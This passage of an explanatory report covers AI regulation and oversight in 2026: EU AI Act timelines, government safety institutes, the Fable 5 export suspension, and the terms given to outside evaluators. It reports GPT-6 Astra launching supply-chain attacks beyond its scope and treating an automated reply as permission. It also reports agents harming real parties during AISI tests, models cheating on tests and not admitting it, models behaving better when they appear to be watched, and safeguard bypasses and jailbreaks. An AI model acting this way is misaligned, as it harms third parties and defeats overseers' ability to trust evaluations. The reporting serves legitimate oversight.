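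The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead postpones the duties to fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start. It attributes the delay partly to late standards and partly to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to assume that another late standard will bring another extension.

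The postponement will affect some products for longer than 16 months. If the company puts its recruitment software on the market in November 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Software for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. A job applicant could therefore be assessed by an older system without any of these protections well after the official start date.

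### A code without a standards committee

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Most developers of these models have duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, also have to test for and reduce serious dangers. Article 55 requires them to test with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that no standards for these tests existed.

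Paskov and colleagues wanted standards to ensure that a test measures what it is meant to measure, predicts behaviour outside the test, and gives the same result when somebody else runs it on other equipment. Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, for example, did not account for users who remove the model's safeguards, which they can do cheaply. Paskov and colleagues proposed that a group of independent researchers, within the bodies that the AI Act created, write standards and keep them up to date.

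The Act allowed a code of practice to serve until standards were ready. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They began work in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on their drafts, but the chairs alone decided what to change. Model developers also got separate workshops with the chairs, which civil society groups criticised as privileged access.

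The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025. In the third draft they moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of optional ones, leaving four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Human rights groups and members of the European Parliament objected to the change. The final code, published in July 2025, kept those four but also required developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. It came out two months late, but the chairs had finished it in under ten months, while EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's request to its citation.

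The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Commitment 8 of that chapter requires a developer to name who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The developer must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in October 2026, interprets this commitment and adds a detailed checklist, which suggests that the code had left much open. The report draws on methods from other safety-critical industries.

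The code also requires developers to define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, but it does not set common levels, so OpenAI and Anthropic can keep the different danger thresholds in their own frameworks. They have to explain these thresholds to the Commission, which can object if it finds them inadequate.

### Meta refuses, and xAI signs one chapter

In August 2025 the Commission listed 26 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed although it worried that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe.

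Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He was right that the code adds detail; Article 55 does not mention a risk culture, for example. But a code meant to explain how to comply with a short article has to add something to it, and Meta could reject the additions without breaking the law.

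Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and Meta must do the same for all of its duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that non-signers compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warned that they may receive more requests for information. Meta can avoid the code's commitments, but it will probably have to compare its own methods with the code when defending them.

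Signing the code gives less protection than following a harmonised standard. Regulation 2026/1744 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it in a formal act. Signatories can still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, because the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The Commission has also said that it may take their commitments into account when setting fines.

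### The first demands for information

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

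One set of requests asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. The Act itself imposes this duty, so it also applies to companies that refuse to sign the code.

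These requests are an early step in an investigation and do not mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission would then have to choose the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts, and the developer could dispute each choice.

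## Government testers and AI developers in the United States and Britain

Unlike the European Commission, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain cannot demand information from developers or fine them. They depend on developers for access to closed models. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline within hours. It used a power held by another part of the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI.

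### Testing by agreement

The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 so that their own staff could check developers' claims about their models. No law gives either institute a right to access a model before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

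Developers get free expert testing in return. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which could have let a sophisticated attacker control a user's session. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time.

The institutes' first two joint tests covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had access to both models before release, but published their findings on Sonnet on 19 November 2024, 28 days after its release, and on o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. The published reports came too late to inform decisions about releasing the models, though the developers had seen the results earlier.

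An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR puts the review window at 30 days in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for an AI model, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes.

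Voluntary access also affects what the institutes can publish. AISI said early on that it would release selected results and hold back proprietary or security-sensitive details. A tester that angers a developer could lose access to the developer's next model. AISI has still published some unflattering results, including those on GPT-6 Astra described below.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and its work on cyber,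 biological and chemical risks. Besides testing American models, it also had to assess rival countries' AI and guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they flag as potentially harmful. The US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

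The government's export order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the only quick way to comply was to shut off both models for everyone, which it did.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The Commerce Department had sent it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly.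 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The finding that prompted the order came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, not from CAISI. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed this on 30 June. The company's statement on the day of the order had mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and already known, and had said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

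How the report led to the order is less certain, because the main account relies on unnamed sources. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called. An official said the administration spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with governments. Some later summaries, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter. In Axios' account, the government set the 90-minute deadline in a phone call more than four hours before the letter arrived.

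Anthropic disputed both the significance of the finding and the standard the government had applied. It tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. At least eight models could produce the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

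These retests are good evidence that the Amazon report revealed no unusual ability. They don't show how much more the same method might have unlocked, and officials could reasonably have worried about a bypass found within days of the launch. Anthropic also made an argument about the standard that is harder to answer. It said that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so a standard that justified a recall over just one would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

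The government reversed its decision in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, in a letter quoted by Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were both "extraordinarily strong". If they did say that about the old safeguards, the government's own experts weakened the case for the order after it had taken effect.

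The settlement included a better classifier. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. This gave the government influence over future models, four weeks after an executive order had disclaimed any power to license them. One person told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request and gave it only to vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

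It isn't clear that the law reaches this far. When someone abroad sends a prompt to a model on an American server and reads the reply, the model itself never leaves the country, and the Harvard Law Review essay says it is unsettled whether the provider has exported anything. In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic complied with the order and Lutnick then withdrew it, so no court had to decide the question.

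Anthropic got no notice and no threshold it could have checked in advance, whereas Apple at least gave certificate issuers notice of its limit and stated it in days.

Anthropic has since proposed a threshold of sorts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with four criteria:

- how far the method takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
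- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's evidence is correct, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. The scale would have given developers and officials common terms for their argument in June. But the company whose product the government had just suspended wrote the first version. Someone also still has to decide how much each criterion counts and what score justifies taking a model away from its users.

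### Which version to test

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a test with the safeguards off would give much the same result for both. It would measure what the model can do but not how well Fable's safeguards worked, which was the question that divided Anthropic and the government. AISI runs most of its cyber tests this way. Developers let it switch off their classifiers so that it can measure a model's underlying abilities, and AISI acknowledges that the public does not get models in this form.

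In September 2026 AISI published a test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model a security exercise in a simulated environment to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. AISI was worried about attacks on the software supply chain, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a program that other people will install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others.

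Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who got that answer from a manager might also have felt free to go ahead, so some of these runs are not clear cases of disobedience.

Skill may also explain part of the difference between the models. The percentages count only completed attacks, and Sol might have started some that it couldn't finish. But AISI found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

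The figure of 29.2 per cent comes from a test with OpenAI's classifiers off, so it cannot show how often Astra would do this as a product. If the classifiers stopped nine in ten of these attacks, the rate would fall to about 3 per cent, and if they stopped 99 in a hundred, to 0.3 per cent. AISI also warned that Astra might have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The scenario drew on earlier incidents, so it tested a situation in which AI models were already known to misbehave.

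OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion by testing more ordinary work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers' use of its coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. Both results can be true, because Astra may overstep less often in everyday programming and more often in an attack exercise, where it is told to break into something. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a customer who wants help with a website, and AISI's to one who plans to use Astra for security testing.

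Testing a model without its safeguards is still appropriate for some decisions. Thieves might steal a model, attackers might bypass its classifiers, and developers give some vetted customers versions with fewer restrictions. A government preparing its hospitals and power companies for attack should assume that somebody will eventually use a model of this ability without its safeguards. For a decision about public release, testers also need to attack the product with its safeguards on, as CAISI and AISI did with Fable 5. Publishing both results would show how much of a product's safety depends on its safeguards.

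Even without safeguards, a test's results depend on many other choices. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had no security staff to respond to the attack, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. All three probably made the task easier, but a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it also said that many real networks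 may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Realistic conditions can also endanger people outside the test. During cyber tests in July 2026, AISI gave models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the models' classifiers. Agents then took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Investigators identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI; most of the others involved Mythos 5. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not isolated the agents from the internet, and thought the outcome entirely predictable given that it had also removed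 the classifiers. AISI disclosed the incident itself and has since tightened its security. But its safety tests of other organisations' models were themselves unsafe, and the people affected had not agreed to take part.

### American tests of Chinese models

The institutes can test a model without an agreement with its developer if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as many Chinese developers do. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the Commerce Department to have CAISI evaluate Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. On 30 September CAISI published a broader evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

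The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also calculated that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.

The gap was much wider on security. CAISI tested R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model. When testers applied a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. On political questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many Chinese government claims that CAISI classed as misleading.

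Lutnick announced the results, saying that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes modified open models, called the evaluation a political attack presented as science. He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models, and that people who run the weights on their own computers do not send their data to China.

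Hartford was right about the announcement, in which a department that promotes American exports advertised American products. A buyer would discount similar claims from any other seller. CAISI's measurements are more credible than the announcement, because CAISI described its methods and anyone can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat many of the tests.

The design still favoured the American models in places. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, but it could reach the closed American models only through their developers' services, which can include extra filters. The jailbreak test therefore partly compared DeepSeek's model alone with American models plus any filters their developers had added. That comparison is reasonable for a company that plans to run DeepSeek's weights itself without adding filters, but less so for one choosing between two online services. The political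 test covered Chinese government narratives and no American ones, so it couldn't show whether American models repeat their own government's claims.

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A second government's tester therefore agrees that Chinese models are behind, although Britain is a close American ally and works with the same companies. Lutnick's word "dominates" looks too strong given the narrowing gap.

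### Joint tests between countries

CAISI and AISI belong to an international network of government institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members run joint tests partly to learn whether different institutes get the same results when they test the same model. American, British and Singaporean staff led the first exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a given text.

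A second exercise, led by Singapore, showed that test results can depend heavily on how answers are marked. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and gave them to two open models. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and how often the AI judge agreed with the human judges also varied. An institute that relied only on the AI judge could therefore mistake poor marking in Telugu for a difference in the model's safety.

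In July 2025 the network turned to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on cyberattacks. The institutes focused more on problems with test methods than on ranking the models, because an agent's score depends on settings such as the number of steps it may take.

The Zero Energy results show how large this effect can be. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. If a second institute had tested the same model on the same network with a limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of those runs would have stopped before the end, and it would have reported a success rate of 50 per cent or less, unless the model had used fewer tokens. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast AI seems to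 be progressing.

Institutes also have to agree on how to treat cheating, which greatly changed METR's estimate for Sol. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Two institutes with identical settings could still report different scores if only one read the transcripts closely enough to notice the cheating.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice, but its members don't have to follow what it agrees on. It also has no access of its own to closed models. The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, and an institute that wants to repeat another's test of an unreleased model still needs the developer's permission.

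## Outside evaluators: who may test, on what terms, and who may publish

Like CAISI and AISI, third-party evaluators such as METR need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased closed model, but they have no government backing if the developer refuses. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, on quite different terms.

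### From contract to publication

OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. One group was a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team warned that it could not reliably judge GPT-4's dangers without testing the final version and training the model further itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the team's early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots.

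Evaluations have since become more elaborate, but they still tend to go through five stages, and the developer can limit the result at each one.

1. The two sides agree a contract. The developer chooses the evaluator and can narrow the question. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in a developer's models, but its first assessment for OpenAI covers a single training run.
2. The developer provides access. It decides which models the evaluator sees, and whether the evaluator also gets the models' private reasoning, the training records and time with staff.
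3. The evaluator runs its tests, within whatever time and computing power it has. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack with a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.
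4. The developer reviews the draft. It may correct mistakes, ask for redactions or delay the report. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.
5. The evaluator publishes, if the contract allows it to do so without the developer's approval.

Some of these limits are reasonable. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, so the developer should have time to repair the safeguards first. Redactions can also be harmless. In 2025 METR let OpenAI review its public report on GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later said the report had left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions, and such a review was reasonable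 for a report not meant as formal oversight.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models with METR and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR wrote each developer a private report, then wrote a public report after the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than before each release, so evaluators don't have to rush to finish before a launch.

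A developer's power to block publication does the most damage when readers don't know how many tests took place. Suppose half of all new models have a certain flaw, and an outside test detects it 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If only one test was run, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 to 29 per cent. If the developer commissioned three independent tests and released only one clean report, the chance falls only to 44 per cent, because a flawed model will pass at least one of the three 78 per cent of the time.

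An evaluator's apparent identity can also distort the result. In August 2026 the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on who appeared to be talking to them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to be employees of AI companies. An evaluator who works from an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer does.

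### Who the evaluators are, and who pays them

METR is probably the best-known evaluator of frontier models. In August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. It says it takes no funding from frontier developers, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits for research.

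METR refuses developers' money but still depends on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what they were avoiding saying as a result. An evaluator may also need the developer's help to interpret its results, as METR did when it used OpenAI's benchmark scores to put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in context.

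Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers or work against them. SecureBio, a non-profit, studies biological risks. Goodfire, a company, makes tools for examining what happens inside a model. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looked a lot like contract work.

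Large commercial firms also evaluate AI systems. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, does so for clients. Its head of AI said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many existing tests measure only performance and neglect, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His firm sells evaluations, but the criticism is fair of the coding benchmarks that developers usually advertise. Accenture, the consulting firm, owns Faculty, an AI business that is to evaluate Anthropic's models. Accenture has another interest in Anthropic, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude.

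### Two pledges and three dismissals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, partly to verify a slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would follow.

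Both companies then had to turn the promise into contracts. Reuters reported in October that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story republished by NDTV, explains that this was hard to settle because the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

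Around the start of October, during these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

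Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied leaking them, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said OpenAI tolerated good-faith mistakes, agreed with the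 researchers' call to keep models monitorable, and was finalising contracts with outside evaluators. According to Wall Street Journal sources quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise legitimate concerns and still break a rule about confidential documents. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company has not described the breach. Its policy of keeping personnel matters private is reasonable, and evaluators could not expect much access if staff ignored the rules on sharing information. But even if the dismissals were justified, the company's silence leaves the remaining staff guessing how much they can safely tell an evaluator.

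The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI did not end the relationship. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four evaluators, along with Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) sorts evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also get access like an employee's. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio was in the lowest, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

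The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. NDTV and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe METR's terms, and thezvi and Mother Jones quote Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property |
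| Staff | May share information as they would with a colleague working on the same risks | OpenAI approves whom Apollo may speak to |
| Redactions | Information in "narrow, predefined categories" | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

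Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's reports, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The two companies' stated principles on editorial control are therefore quite similar. They differ more in how evaluators gather evidence.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule keeps a misremembered conversation from becoming a published finding. But it also lets the company block publication of a witness's account that no document supports, and people are often the only source for things nobody wrote down.

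OpenAI's other three agreements are even narrower in some respects. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement. Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are at checking whether models act as their developers intend. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. thezvi points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

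Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to any employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR in reply that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It added that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company had the final say on much of what evaluators would investigate.

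OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord on independent assessment, and it may well satisfy them. But it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, because evaluators can discuss their work with only a short list of colleagues. OpenAI was also under pressure at the time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, about 80 in all by the state's count.

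### METR's first reports from inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two reports based on its access to Anthropic. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the part of Anthropic's August report that covered automated AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, but Anthropic was not obliged to change its assessment in response.

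The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it didn't want confidential details to help its rivals move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

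This is a lot of redaction for a company that had promised three weeks earlier to limit it to narrow categories. METR describes broader terms, under which Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it speeds up research could help competitors, and it has argued that racing makes AI more dangerous. But the same details would show how close the company is to automating its research, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence that both METR and Anthropic found uncertain.

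METR had less to work with when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material it had: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The new arrangement lets evaluators see much more, without necessarily increasing what the public can see.

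A column in the Financial Express proposed settling such disputes by having an independent reviewer with security expertise choose what to withhold, while the evaluator's conclusions and any serious disagreement would stay public. Neither company has announced anything like this. Krywko reports that Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

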